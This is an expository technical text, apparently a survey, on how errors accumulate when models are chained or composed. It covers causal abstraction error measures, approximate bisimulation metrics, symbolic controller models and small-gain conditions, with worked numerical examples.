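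To see where the extra divergence comes from, split the logarithm. For every reading n, the ratio M(n)/M''(n) is the product of M(n)/M'(n) and M'(n)/M''(n), so the logarithms add exactly:

```
KL(M | M'') = KL(M | M') + Σ M(n) · ln( M'(n) / M''(n) )
    1.52    =    0.22    +              1.30
```

The last sum contains the same logarithms as the divergence from M' to M'', but weights them by M instead of M'. M' gives readings of 4 or more about 100 times as much probability as M'' does. This ratio contributes only 0.16 to the divergence from M' to M'', because such readings are rare under M'. They are almost five times as likely under M, so the same ratio contributes 0.77 to the divergence from M to M''.

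The overall Jensen–Shannon distance is 0.37, less than 0.42, the sum of the distances for the two steps. This measure compares each distribution with the average of the two distributions. An outcome can be at most twice as probable under either distribution as under the average, so the logarithm of that ratio never exceeds ln 2.

### Events that a model almost rules out

Rischel and Weichwald prove in an appendix that for any small ε and any large K, there are three distributions on a finite set where the KL divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third are both below ε, but the divergence from the first to the third exceeds K.

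Rischel and Weichwald's proof begins with three distributions on the positive integers. The reference distribution is proportional to 1/x², the middle one is proportional to 1/x³, and the final one equals 1/2^x. The logarithm of a ratio with 1/2^x in the denominator grows in proportion to x. Averaging x with weights 1/x³ gives a finite number, but averaging it with weights 1/x² gives the sum of 1/x, which is infinite. They then blend the distributions to make the error at each step as small as they like while the total error stays infinite. Finally, they merge all integers from some large N upwards into a single value, which makes the set finite and the total error finite but very large.

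Two outcomes are enough to show the same effect. Suppose a pump fails on a given day with probability a in M, a² in M' and e^(−K/a) in M''. The divergence from M to M' is less than a·ln(1/a), and the divergence from M' to M'' is less than a²·K/a = a·K, so both tend to zero as a shrinks. But the divergence from M to M'' tends to K, because it contains the term a·K/a. With a = 0.001 and K = 10, the divergence is 0.006 for the first step, 0.010 for the second and 9.99 from M to M''.

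A divergence of 9.99 is reasonable here, because the pump fails about once in three years in M and practically never in M''. An insurer who relied on M'' could go bankrupt, yet the Jensen–Shannon distance between M and M'' is only 0.02, even in bits. So a guarantee that the Jensen–Shannon errors add is of little use to anyone who depends on rare events.

Such a user could instead measure error by the largest logarithm of the ratio over all outcomes. Logarithms of ratios add outcome by outcome, so their maximum obeys the triangle inequality. It also doesn't grow under composition. For the pump, this error is 6.9 from M to M' and almost 10,000 from M' to M''. It is infinite whenever the simpler model gives zero probability to something that can happen.

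### A relabelling that doubles distances

The Wasserstein metric obeys the triangle inequality, but composition can increase it, as in Rischel and Weichwald's example of relabelling two points, which doubles the distance between them. Suppose M predicts one point with certainty and M' predicts the other, at distance 1. M'' then restates the prediction of M' without error in a space Y, where the same points are at distance 2. The steps have errors of 1 and 0, but M and M'' differ by 2. After ten such restatements, each with zero error and each doubling the distance, the overall error is 1,024.

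The errors add again if every map is short, which a change of scale can sometimes achieve. Halving all distances in Y makes the relabelling short, but an error of 1 in the new units is an error of 2 in the old ones. The modeller still has to decide how large an error is tolerable in Y.

No choice of scale helps if the map has a jump. *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, uses El Niño, a climate pattern in the equatorial Pacific, as its running example. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures on a grid. The simple model has one variable for the wind and one for the temperature pattern, and El Niño is one of the few values the temperature variable can take. Suppose El Niño begins when the average temperature is half a degree above normal. Two detailed models that predict 0.45 and 0.55 degrees above normal differ by only 0.1 degrees,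 but after the map is applied, only the second predicts El Niño.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern show that the order of the steps therefore matters. They distinguish an exact abstraction, which changes the variables without error, from an approximation, which keeps the variables and changes the equations. If an exact abstraction comes first and an approximation with error α follows, the total error is at most α. If the approximation comes first, the total error is at most k·α, where

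```
k = largest value of   (distance between the two states after translation)
                       ───────────────────────────────────────────────────
                            (distance between them before translation)
```

We take the maximum over the permitted interventions and background conditions, and the two states are the ones the original and approximate models produce. So k is a Lipschitz constant that only has to hold for pairs of states that occur together. In the El Niño example, the pair at 0.45 and 0.55 degrees makes k at least 10 if we count the distance between the presence and absence of El Niño as 1. If both models always stayed on the same side of the threshold, k would be zero for this variable.

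Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern give two examples to show that an approximate abstraction can't always be split into these two kinds of step. With such a split, we could find out how much of the error comes from the equations and how much from the change of variables. The ideal gas law seems to allow one, since we first treat the collisions between molecules as frictionless and elastic, and then replace the molecules' kinetic energy with a temperature.

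The cholesterol models show that one of the two orders, abstracting exactly and then approximating, can fail. The simple model gave a risk of 40 per cent where the detailed one gave 60 per cent for high LDL and 20 per cent for high HDL. An exact model in terms of total cholesterol would have to give both 60 and 20 per cent for the same intervention, so none exists. The other order works, because we can first change the detailed model so that both cases have a risk of 40 per cent, and then abstract from it exactly.

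### Exact on every arrow, wrong along the path

Even within a single abstraction, a modeller who checks one arrow at a time can miss a large error. In *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023) calculate a separate error for each pair of variable sets. The error from X to Y is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two models' predictions for Y after an intervention on X. They prove that the error from X to Z can be nonzero even when the errors from X to Y and from Y to Z are both zero.

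In their counterexample, the detailed model has the arrows X → Y → Z and also an arrow directly from X to Z, which the simple model lacks. For example, let X be whether a window is open, which it is half the time, Y whether a heater is on, and Z the change in the room's temperature. A sensor switches the heater on exactly when the window is open. The heater adds one degree and the open window removes one.

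If somebody opens the window, the heater comes on and the temperature stays the same. If somebody switches the heater on by hand, the window doesn't change, so the temperature rises by one degree half the time and stays the same otherwise. If somebody switches the heater off by hand, the temperature falls by one degree half the time.

In a simple model, the window affects only the heater, and the heater affects the temperature with exactly these odds. This model correctly predicts how the window affects the heater and how intervening on the heater affects the temperature. But when the window is open, it predicts a one-degree rise half the time, although the temperature never changes. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and actual temperature distributions is 0.56, using base-2 logarithms.

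The two correct predictions refer to different experiments. Intervening on the heater cuts its link with the window, so the window is open or shut at random. Intervening on the window leaves this link intact, and the two effects cancel. Zennaro and colleagues note that composing the probability tables is valid in itself. However, the result isn't the table for intervening on X and observing Z.

They call this kind of composition "vertical". It runs along a causal path inside one abstraction, whereas a chained abstraction runs from model to model. They prove that errors add for chains, so the counterexample doesn't conflict with the additive theorem. The error in that theorem is also defined as the largest over all interventions, including those on the window, and by that definition this abstraction would have an error of at least 0.56.

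Interventions on several variables at once cause a similar problem. Zennaro and colleagues show that zero error for interventions on W_1 alone and on W_2 alone doesn't imply zero error for setting both. For example, suppose a staircase lamp has a switch at each end, flipping either switch changes the lamp, and each switch is up half the time. A model in which the lamp is on with probability one half, whatever the switches do, is correct when an intervention sets only one switch but always wrong when it sets both.

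A careful modeller therefore has to check many combinations. With ten variables in the simple model, there are 57,002 ways to choose one non-empty set to intervene on and a separate one to observe. Zennaro and colleagues propose smaller sets of checks, including the *parental assessment set*, which pairs each variable that has causes with its direct causes in the simple model. For the window and heater, these pairs are window–heater and heater–temperature, so checking only these pairs would give an error of zero for the whole abstraction.

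Smaller sets can still be better for a specific purpose. In one simulation, Zennaro and colleagues looked for an abstraction that would reproduce a simple model's predictions of lung cancer under three environmental conditions. Those predictions were 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. An abstraction chosen with the parental set gave 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807. One chosen with all pairs in which the intervention can affect the outcome was further off, at 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438, because it was a compromise between many interventions that didn't interest the user.

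An abstraction can also have an error of zero because the simple model carries no information. If that model has one variable with one possible value, both routes always end at that value. In one example, Zennaro and colleagues compare an abstraction with an error of about 0.385 to an abstraction to such a one-value model, which has an error of zero. They therefore define another measure, *interventional information loss*, which translates the simple model's prediction back into the detailed variables before comparing. This measure reflects the lost detail and also adds along a chain of models.

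### Average errors and shifted inputs

Worst-case errors are often too pessimistic or too hard to compute, so researchers use averages. For probabilistic models, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern average the distance between two predictions over the background conditions, then take the largest average over all interventions. If all models in a chain have the same variables and distribution of background conditions, the overall error is at most the sum of the errors at each step. This follows because the triangle inequality holds for each background condition, and averaging both sides with the same weights preserves it.

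They also consider averaging over the detailed interventions that can implement a simple one. For the cholesterol models, this avoids the misleading error of zero because the definition averages the distances. The distance is 20 points under each diet, so the average is also 20.

Another of their definitions sets the error to the probability that two predictions differ by at least β. This can suit a user who doesn't mind small differences, but the sum of the steps' errors may not bound the error of the whole. Suppose β is one degree, and each of two steps raises the predicted temperature by 0.6 degrees. Neither change reaches β, so each step has an error of zero. Together they raise the prediction by 1.2 degrees every time, so the error of the whole is 1. A valid bound requires a stricter threshold for the steps. If the whole is off by at least β, at least one of the two steps must be off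 by at least β/2, so adding the probabilities of these smaller discrepancies gives a valid bound.

With componentwise replacement, the trouble is that the replaced parts themselves change the distribution. Consider two parts in series that receive only integers:

```
original parts:      f_1(x) = x           f_2(x) = 0
replacement parts:   g_1(x) = x + 0.01    g_2(x) = 0 if x is an integer, 1 otherwise
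```

Someone who tests each replacement on the inputs of the original system finds an error of 0.01 for g_1 and 0 for g_2 on every integer. But g_1 turns every integer into a non-integer, so the replaced system always returns 1 where the original returns 0. If g_2 returned a million for non-integers instead of 1, the measured errors would stay the same and the accumulated error would be a million.

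Testing g_2 on more integers would never reveal this, just as testing a transcoder on the original model's activations doesn't show how it behaves on shifted ones.

An average error can grow only moderately if the inputs shift only moderately. If no input is more than C times as probable in the replaced system as in the original, a part's average local error in the replaced system is at most C times its average in the original, since each term of the average grows by a factor of at most C. In the example no such C exists, because every input that reaches g_2 in the replaced system has probability zero in the original. The air conditioners have a milder form of the same problem, because KL is also an average, and replacing M by M' gave very low weight to the readings on which M'' is most wrong.

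### Errors over a set of environments

A modeller who expects the conditions to change can also define the error over many distributions from the start. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, call the distribution of a model's background conditions its *environment*. An exact transformation has to hold in one environment, and a uniform transformation has to hold in all of them. Felekis and colleagues choose a set in between, containing every environment within a certain Wasserstein distance of the observed data. They look for the translation with the smallest worst-case error over this set, averaged over interventions.

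Their translation is a matrix T that multiplies the detailed variables, so its Lipschitz constant is the matrix norm ‖T‖. If the detailed model's background values may shift by a total of r_L and the simple model's by r_H, then for a single intervention

```
worst error ≤ error on the observed data + ‖T‖ · r_L + r_H
```

Felekis and colleagues square this bound and average it over the interventions. The first shift is multiplied by ‖T‖ because it passes through the translation. With an observed error of 0.5, shifts of 0.2 and 0.1, and ‖T‖ = 3, the worst error is at most 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2.

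They tested the method by adding noise to the models' variables. On coloured images of handwritten digits, with noise added to every sample, its average error was 215 when they used a formula to set the size of the shifts it allowed for, and 48 with the size that performed best. The same kind of training with no allowance for shifts had an error of 22,201, and the best rival method had 471. On data from battery manufacturing, the method's errors were 297 and 268 respectively, compared with 320, with standard deviations of around 150. In simulations with linear models and little or no noise, training without an allowance for shifts did slightly better, so the protection increases error slightly when conditions stay the same.

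These experiments involve one abstraction at a time. For a chain of abstractions, the triangle inequality bounds the error if we measure it as a Wasserstein distance and take the maximum over both interventions and environments. Let ε_1 be the maximum error from M to M', and ε_2 the maximum error from M' to M'', where T' translates M' to M''. If the sets of environments for the two steps share at least one environment of M', the error from M to M'' is at most ‖T'‖·ε_1 + ε_2.

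One shared environment is enough because Felekis and colleagues pair every environment of the detailed model with every environment of the simple one. This pairing also makes the errors large. If the simple model makes different predictions in two environments, a single prediction from the detailed model can't match both, so the worst error can't be zero however good the translation is. If we average over interventions instead, the errors of the two steps add only if the second step's average weights each intervention on M' by how often the first step's interventions translate into it.

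## Approximate bisimulation: errors over a chain of models and over time

A causal model makes one prediction for each intervention, but a heating system runs indefinitely, and a simplified model of it may be accurate for a minute and useless after an hour. Control engineers therefore look for error bounds that hold at every moment. They also chain models, for example by removing some variables and then rounding the rest. For both purposes they compare systems move by move, a method computer scientists first developed for concurrent programs.

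### Matching every move

Let S and T be transition systems with the same inputs and with outputs in the same units. A *simulation* of S by T is a set of pairs of states, one from each system. The two states in a pair have the same output, and for every move S can make from its state, T has a move under the same input such that the two new states also form a pair in the set. If each starting state of S is paired with some starting state of T, then T can follow S forever, because each matching move leads to a pair from which T can match the next one.

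T may also behave in ways that S never does. A model in which the temperature can jump anywhere at any time simulates every other model of the room. A *bisimulation* rules this out by requiring the same set of pairs to work in both directions, so that S can also follow T.

Physical measurements are almost never exactly equal, so Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, allow the outputs to differ by a tolerance ε. A set R of pairs (s, t) is an *ε-approximate bisimulation* if every pair in it satisfies three conditions:

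```
1. The outputs of s and t differ by at most ε.
2. For every move s → s' there is a move t → t' under the same input, with (s', t') in R.
3. For every move t → t' there is a move s → s' under the same input, with (s', t') in R.
```

ε appears only in condition 1, but the other two conditions keep the pair of states in R, so the outputs stay within ε of each other at every later step. Two systems are approximately bisimilar with precision ε if such a set R exists and pairs each starting state of either system with a starting state of the other. The *bisimulation metric* is the smallest ε for which this holds (strictly, the greatest lower bound of such values), or infinity if no ε works.

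Engineers can use the metric to prove that a system is safe. Suppose a room must never exceed 30 °C, and a simple model of it never exceeds 29 °C. If the simple model is within 0.5 °C of the detailed one, the detailed model never exceeds 29.5 °C. The proof needs only the half of the definition that requires the simple model to follow the detailed one.

### Why the tolerances add

Suppose R_1 is an ε_1-approximate bisimulation between M and M', and R_2 is an ε_2-approximate bisimulation between M' and M''. Let R be the set of pairs (x, z) for which there is a state y of M' with (x, y) in R_1 and (y, z) in R_2. Then R is an (ε_1 + ε_2)-approximate bisimulation between M and M''.

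For condition 1, the output of x is within ε_1 of the output of y, which is within ε_2 of the output of z, so by the triangle inequality the outputs of x and z are within ε_1 + ε_2 of each other. For condition 2, let M move from x to x'. Because (x, y) is in R_1, M' can move from y to some y' with (x', y') in R_1. Because (y, z) is in R_2, M'' can match this move by going from z to some z' with (y', z') in R_2. The state y' links x' to z', so (x', z') is in R. Condition 3 follows in the same way, starting from a move of M''. Linking the starting states through M' completes the proof.

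The bisimulation metric therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so errors add along a chain, as in the theorem for causal models. The modeller again needs no Lipschitz constants, here because all the systems' outputs are on the same scale. The bound also does not depend on how long the systems run. If two simplifications have precisions of 0.1 °C and 0.2 °C, the final model is within 0.3 °C of the original after a minute and after a year. ε_1 and ε_2 already include any error that accumulates over time, so the difficulty is finding a finite ε for a single step of the chain.

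### Same sequences, different branches

It might seem simpler to compare the output sequences that two systems can produce. The *language distance* does this. It is the smallest tolerance within which every sequence of either system has a counterpart in the other, with the same inputs and with outputs that stay close throughout. Girard (2013), in *Symbolic Control of Incrementally Stable Systems*, gives a small example in which the two distances disagree. The numbers are outputs:

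```
T1:   0 → 1 → 2 or 4

T2:   0 → 1 → 2
      0 → 1 → 4      (two different states have output 1)

T3:   0 → 1 → 3
```

T1 and T2 can produce only the same two output sequences, (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 4), so their language distance is 0. Their bisimulation distance is 2. If T2 moves to the state with output 1 that leads only to 2, T1 can match this only by moving to its own state with output 1, from which it can still go to 4. If T1 then goes to 4, T2 can only go to 2, and the outputs differ by 2.

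In T1 the outcome stays open until the last step, whereas in T2 the first step settles it. The two systems produce the same set of complete records, but to make T2 follow T1 as it runs, we must choose a branch of T2 before T1's outcome is known. If we choose wrongly, the resulting error is within a tolerance of 2.

T3 is at distance 1 from each of the others, because its output of 3 differs by 1 from both 2 and 4. The chain from T1 through T3 to T2 has two errors of 1 and an accumulated error of 2, so the accumulated error can equal the sum in the proof above. By language distance, the two errors are also 1, but the distance from T1 to T2 is 0.

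The bisimulation distance is never smaller than the language distance, and Girard and Pappas show that the two are equal for deterministic systems, which have no branches. For a pure safety question about T1 and T2, the language distance of 0 would be the better one to use, but language distances are generally hard to compute. Girard explains that finding a good counterpart for a sequence may require knowing the whole sequence in advance, whereas bisimulation allows a search one move at a time.

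### Functions that certify a bound

A system with continuous variables has infinitely many pairs of states, so nobody can check them one by one. Girard and Pappas instead look for a *bisimulation function*, which assigns a number V(s, t) to every pair and satisfies

```
V(s, t) ≥ distance between the outputs of s and t
V(s, t) ≥ max over moves s → s' of ( min over matching moves t → t' of V(s', t') )
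```

together with the second inequality with the roles of s and t exchanged. For every move of one system, the other then has a matching move that does not increase V. The pairs with V(s, t) ≤ ε therefore form an ε-approximate bisimulation. To bound the metric, one takes the worst starting state of either system, gives the other system its best reply, and reads off V.

Engineers use a similar tool, the *Lyapunov function*, to prove that a single system settles down. It is a quantity, like energy, that never increases as the system runs. A bisimulation function plays this role for the difference between two systems. Any bisimulation function gives an upper bound on the metric, and under some continuity conditions the smallest one gives the metric exactly.

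A worked case appears in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* (2005), an earlier paper by Girard and Pappas. One system has a disturbance u that may take any value between 0 and 1 at any time, and the simpler system leaves it out:

```
dx_1/dt = −x_1 + u
dx_2/dt = −x_2
```

The difference x_1 − x_2 shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, while the disturbance pushes it up at a rate of at most 1, so the difference decreases whenever it exceeds 1. Therefore V = max(|x_1 − x_2|, 1) never increases, and if both systems start at zero, their outputs stay within 1 of each other. No smaller bound holds for this pair, since a constant disturbance of 1 drives x_1 towards 1 while x_2 stays at 0. A better simple model would use the constant 0.5 in place of u, which halves the bound.

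Girard and Pappas prove that a function of this kind exists for any two stable linear systems with bounded inputs and outputs in the same space. If the starting states are also bounded, the distance between the systems is always finite. This is a weak kind of agreement, because it holds even between a stable model of a boiler and a stable model of a bridge if both outputs are plain numbers. Whether one model can usefully stand in for the other therefore depends on the size of ε.

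In an unstable system, differences between the two models grow, so in general no fixed tolerance holds for all time. Girard and Pappas handle such systems by requiring the unstable parts of the models to match exactly and allowing errors only in the stable parts. In the 2007 paper, they apply this method to a 100-variable linear system with a six-dimensional unstable part, aiming to prove that the system never enters an unsafe region.

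A six-variable model kept only the unstable part of the system, and its error bound was too large to settle whether the system was safe. Adding the slowest-fading stable directions gave a ten-variable model with a bound small enough to prove safety. Computing the reachable states took 51 seconds for the original system on a computer of the time, and about 4 seconds for the ten-variable model, including the calculation of its error bound. The six-variable model took less than a second, and it might have been enough if the system had stayed further from the unsafe region.

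### Systems side by side

Bisimulation also gives a bound for one kind of componentwise replacement. In a *synchronous composition*, two systems run together and make their moves under the same inputs, and the output of the whole is the pair of their outputs. Girard and Pappas prove that replacing each system by an approximation yields an approximation of the composition. Julius, D'Innocenzo and colleagues (2009), in *Approximate equivalence and synchronization of metric transition systems*, state the bound explicitly for approximate simulation. If the replacements have precisions δ_1 and δ_2, the composition has precision

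```
δ_1 + δ_2
```

when the distance between two pairs of outputs is the sum of the distances between their members. The proof pairs two states of the compositions whenever their parts form pairs in the two given relations. Each part then matches its counterpart's moves just as it did alone. Since this works in both directions, the sum also bounds the bisimulation distance.

The errors add up here because of how we measure the output. Suppose a building has ten rooms that exchange no heat, and each room's model is accurate to within 0.1 °C. The ten errors can sum to 1 °C, even though no single room is off by more than 0.1 °C. If we instead define the distance between two lists of temperatures as the largest difference in any room, the same relation gives a precision of 0.1 °C for any number of rooms. Nothing amplifies the errors, because no room's temperature is an input to another room's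 model. In a real building, rooms do exchange heat, so the errors could feed back.

Girard and Pappas note that the *reachability distance* is not compositional. It compares only the sets of outputs that two systems ever produce, ignoring when they produce them, so it fails to compose even in this easy case. Suppose two traffic lights at a crossing each alternate between red and green, one starting on red and the other on green. If we replace the light that starts on green with one that starts on red, the reachability distance between the old and new lights is zero, because both show red and green. But the original pair never shows green in both directions, and the new pair does so at every second step.

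Julius and colleagues extend the theory to systems whose moves do not coincide exactly. They allow the inputs or times of two moves to differ within a tolerance, which they track separately from the output error. Suppose two machines always act within 0.1 seconds of each other, and their simplified models shift these actions by up to 0.2 and 0.3 seconds. The composed models approximate the composed machines only if the models are allowed to act up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6 seconds apart. Timing errors and output errors each add up along a chain of models.

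### Rounding to a grid

A computer can search a finite model exhaustively, so engineers often round a continuous state to the points of a grid. Each step of the rounded model then adds a fresh error, and the model may run for millions of steps. Consider a system with one variable x and an input u:

```
original:   x⁺ = 0.5·x + u
rounded:    z⁺ = the grid point nearest to 0.5·z + u
```

Here x⁺ is the next value of x. If neighbouring grid points are η apart, one rounding moves the state by at most η/2. Let R contain all pairs with |x − z| ≤ η. After one step under the same input,

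```
|x⁺ − z⁺| ≤ 0.5·|x − z| + η/2 ≤ 0.5·η + η/2 = η
```

so the new pair is in R as well. Every starting value has a grid point within η/2, which makes R an approximate bisimulation with precision ε = η. The rounded system stays within one grid width for ever, although it rounds at every step.

If the factor is 1 instead of 0.5, so that x⁺ = x + u, the same calculation gives |x⁺ − z⁺| ≤ |x − z| + η/2, and the error can grow by up to half a grid width at each step. For example, with a grid width of 0.1 °C and a heater that adds 0.04 °C per minute, the rounded model starts at 0, computes 0.04, rounds it back to 0 and stays there, while the original warms by 2.4 °C in an hour. With a factor of 0.5 and the same input, the rounded model also stays at 0, but the original never rises above 0.08 °C.

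This drift occurs only with certain inputs. If every input is a multiple of the grid width, rounding the state x + u after the first step doesn't change it, and the error stays at its initial value.

For any factor L below 1, the bound for parts in series gives a precision of (η/2)/(1 − L), which is 5η for L = 0.9 and 50η for L = 0.99. The engineer can achieve any precision by refining the grid, but the closer L is to 1, the finer the grid must be.

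### Systems that forget their past

*Incremental stability* makes rounding harmless. A system has this property if any two trajectories under the same inputs converge, wherever they start. The trajectories need not come to rest, whereas ordinary stability usually concerns convergence to one resting state. The difference between them may grow for a while, as long as it stays within a bound that depends only on its initial size and the elapsed time, and that eventually falls to zero. Girard lists power converters, the thermal behaviour of buildings and road traffic as examples.

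In 2008, Pola, Girard and Tabuada showed how to build approximately bisimilar finite models, called *symbolic models*, for incrementally stable nonlinear control systems. An engineer can then use algorithms for finite machines to design a controller for the finite model. As *Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (2016) explains, software can turn this controller into one for the original system. For instance, if ε is 0.2 °C, a controller that keeps the symbolic temperature between 20.2 and 21.8 °C keeps the real one between 20 and 22 °C.

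Girard states the condition on the grid for systems that switch between a finite number of modes, such as a heater that is on or off. It uses a Lyapunov function of two states that shrinks at a rate κ as both states evolve under the same mode. In the simplest case this function is the ordinary distance. If the model takes a step every τ units of time and one rounding moves the state by at most r, the precision is ε whenever

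```
r ≤ (1 − e^(−κτ)) · ε
```

The factor e^(−κτ) is the fraction of an old error that remains after one step, so it corresponds to L. Under this condition, a shorter time step needs a finer grid, because rounding happens more often and old errors shrink less in between. With κ = 1 and ε = 0.1, rounding errors can be as large as 0.063 with a step of 1, but only 0.0095 with a step of 0.1. In a system with four variables, the shorter step therefore needs almost 2,000 times as many grid points.

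To guarantee a precision of 0.05 for Girard's power converter, the method used a rounding error of at most 0.0003, about 170 times smaller, and the resulting model had 936,000 states. A second model used coarse grids for long steps and fine grids only where the controller needed to switch quickly. It had the same guaranteed precision with 6,000 states, and the computation took 0.6 seconds instead of 9.2.

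Forgetting also makes a grid unnecessary. In x⁺ = 0.5·x + u, the state ten steps ago contributes less than a thousandth of its value to the present state, so the last ten inputs determine the present state almost completely. Girard therefore uses the list of the last N inputs as the state of the symbolic model. For a road with five variables and three traffic-light settings, lists of 10, 12 and 14 inputs gave precisions of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Each extra digit of precision multiplied the number of states by nine, from 59,000 to 4.8 million over the three models. The method would fail in a system like x⁺ = x + u, because an old input matters as much as the latest one.

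### Processes that involve chance

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for programs and protocols that make random choices. Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden (2006), in *Approximate Reasoning for Real-Time Probabilistic Processes*, explain that exact equivalence is too fragile here, because small changes in probability break it and the probabilities in a model are usually estimates. For example, if a process starts task A with probability p and task B otherwise, changing p by either 0.01 or 0.02 makes it inequivalent to the original, even though the smaller change leaves it closer.

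A bisimulation metric for such processes compares the probability distributions that matching moves lead to. It does this with the Wasserstein metric, using the distances between states as the distances that probability must travel. Distances range from 0 to 1, and two processes are at distance 1 if one can take an action that the other cannot. The modeller may also choose a *discount factor* λ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the distance once for each step into the future. With λ = 1, a difference counts in full however late it appears.

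Gebler, Larsen and Tini (2016), in *Compositional Bisimulation Metric Reasoning with Probabilistic Process Calculi*, examine how these distances behave when a programmer builds large processes out of small ones. They sort the standard ways of combining processes by the strength of the guarantee:

| Way of combining processes | Effect on distances |
|---|---|
| one after the other, a choice between them, or in parallel | at most the sum of the distances between the parts |
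| repeating a process, or running an unlimited supply of copies of it | at most a constant times the distance between the parts |
| letting a process copy itself, like the "fork" command of an operating system | no constant works, but the distance tends to zero with that of the parts |

Desharnais and colleagues had earlier proposed non-expansiveness, the property in the top row, as the requirement for reasoning about a system through its parts. Gebler and colleagues object that this excludes every process that repeats, and they propose *uniform continuity* instead. It requires that, for any tolerance on the whole system, there are tolerances on the parts that guarantee it, whatever processes the parts are. All the combinations in the table meet this weaker requirement. Gebler and colleagues apply it to a network protocol, where they derive a guarantee for the whole from assumptions about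 its components, and requirements on the components from a requirement on the whole.

A machine that repeats one job for ever shows where the constant comes from. Suppose the original never fails, while its replacement fails and stops with probability 0.001 in each round, and a round is a single step. Let d be the distance between the two repeating machines. In the first round the replacement either fails, which puts the two at distance 1, or succeeds, which leaves them where they started:

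```
d = λ · (0.001 · 1 + 0.999 · d)
```

With λ = 0.9, the distance is 0.0009 for a single round and 0.0089 for endless repetition, about ten times as much. The ratio can never exceed 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 here. With λ = 1, the solution is d = 1 however small the probability of failure, because the replacement is certain to fail eventually. The constant in this example therefore exists only because the modeller chose to give the distant future less weight. Discounting bounds the error here as incremental stability does for a heated room, except that old errors in the room fade without discounting, while the failed machine stays broken.

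Copying is worse because the number of processes can double at every step. Suppose each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty, and we weight the probability of at least one fault after k steps by 0.9^k. After 22 steps there are about four million copies, a fault is almost certain, and the weighted probability reaches its maximum of 0.097. If the chance is one in a billion, the maximum comes ten steps later and is 0.034, so making each copy a thousand times more reliable reduces the maximum by a factor of less than three.

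## Interconnected control systems: when feedback keeps component errors bounded

The bounds for side-by-side rooms assumed that no heat passes through the walls between them. Real walls let heat through, so a room model that is slightly too warm passes too much heat to the model of the room next door, which then passes too much back. An error in such a loop can return repeatedly to the part that caused it, whereas an error in a series of parts travels towards the output only once.

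Two identical rooms are enough to show the effect. Over one time step, let

```
x_1⁺ = a·x_1 + b·x_2 + u_1
x_2⁺ = a·x_2 + b·x_1 + u_2
```

Here a is the fraction of a temperature difference that a room retains by itself, b is the influence of the neighbouring room, and u is the heating. Suppose a modeller rounds both temperatures to a grid after every step, and each rounding moves a temperature by at most r. If E is the larger of the two rooms' errors, neither error can exceed (a + b)·E + r one step later. When a + b is below 1, errors that start at zero therefore never exceed r/(1 − a − b). For a = 0.5 and r = 0.05 °C, this gives:

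| b | a + b | Bound on the error in either room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.10 °C |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.17 °C |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 °C |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | none; it can grow by 0.05 °C per step |
| 0.6 | 1.1 | none; it can grow exponentially |

In all five rows, a is 0.5, so the effect of each room's past state on its own fades over time. Incremental stability, meaning that trajectories under the same inputs converge, is therefore not enough to keep errors bounded if only the separate parts have it.

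We can also work out the row with b = 0.4 by following the error around the loop. Rounding alone causes an error of at most 0.1 °C in each room. A lasting difference of 1 °C in one room causes a lasting difference of b/(1 − a) = 0.8 °C in the other. The error in a room is therefore at most 0.1 °C from its own rounding, plus 0.08 °C from its neighbour's rounding, plus 0.064 °C from its own rounding after one trip around the loop, and so on, which adds up to 0.5 °C.

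### Parts that act almost together

Julius and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting how the parts interact. In their *approximate synchronization*, the parts perform joint actions whose labels, such as times or input values, may differ by a set tolerance. As in the earlier example of two machines, the modeller must widen this tolerance by the label errors of the two models. The whole system's output error is then at most the sum of the models' output errors.

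This sum holds however strongly the parts affect each other. But the wider tolerance may let the composed models perform joint actions that the original parts, with their tighter tolerance, can't. The sum doesn't limit how far this extra behaviour can stray from the original.

### Small gains

The *gain* of a component is the largest lasting change in its state per unit of lasting change in its input. For the rooms above, the gain is b/(1 − a). A standard condition in control engineering, the *small-gain condition*, requires the product of the gains around a loop to be below 1, so that an error shrinks each time it goes around the loop.

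Since only the product matters, one component may be very sensitive if another is insensitive enough. Let a be 0.5 in both rooms, but let b be 2 in the first room and 0.1 in the second. The gains are 4 and 0.2, and their product is 0.8. With a rounding error of 0.01 °C per step, the two bounds satisfy

```
e_1 = 4·e_2 + 0.02
e_2 = 0.2·e_1 + 0.02
```

which gives e_1 = 0.5 °C and e_2 = 0.12 °C. Working with only the larger error E would have produced no bound here, because a + b is 2.5 in the first room. A small-gain argument gives each component its own bound. The modeller can then report the maximum, 0.5 °C, or the sum, 0.62 °C.

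*Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* extends the condition to networks of any shape. Each component has a rate at which its own differences decay and a sensitivity to its neighbours. The condition asks for a positive number s_i for every component such that

```
decay of i × s_i  >  sum over neighbours j of (sensitivity of i × s_j)
```

The numbers s_i act as tolerances at which every component must remove error faster than its neighbours can supply it. For two components in a loop, with decay rates l_1 and l_2 and sensitivities d_1 and d_2, suitable tolerances exist if d_1·d_2/(l_1·l_2) is below 1. If no such tolerances exist for a network, at least one component is too sensitive to disturbances for its own dynamics to counteract them.

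### Neighbours that nobody controls

Small gains limit how an error spreads, but the modeller also needs a relation between each component and its model that still holds when the components are connected. Ordinary approximate bisimulation isn't quite suited to this, because it treats a neighbouring room's temperature as one more input and lets the system that has to match a move choose all its inputs freely. A controller can choose only the heating in its own room.

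*Disturbance bisimulation* corrects this. Two states form a pair if they are within ε of each other and the following holds in both directions:

```
for every control input of one system
there is a control input of the other such that
for all neighbour signals that start within ε̃ of each other,
the next two states again form a pair
```

The control input comes before the neighbour signals in this definition, so the same input has to work for all of them. The tolerance ε̃ has one entry for each neighbour.

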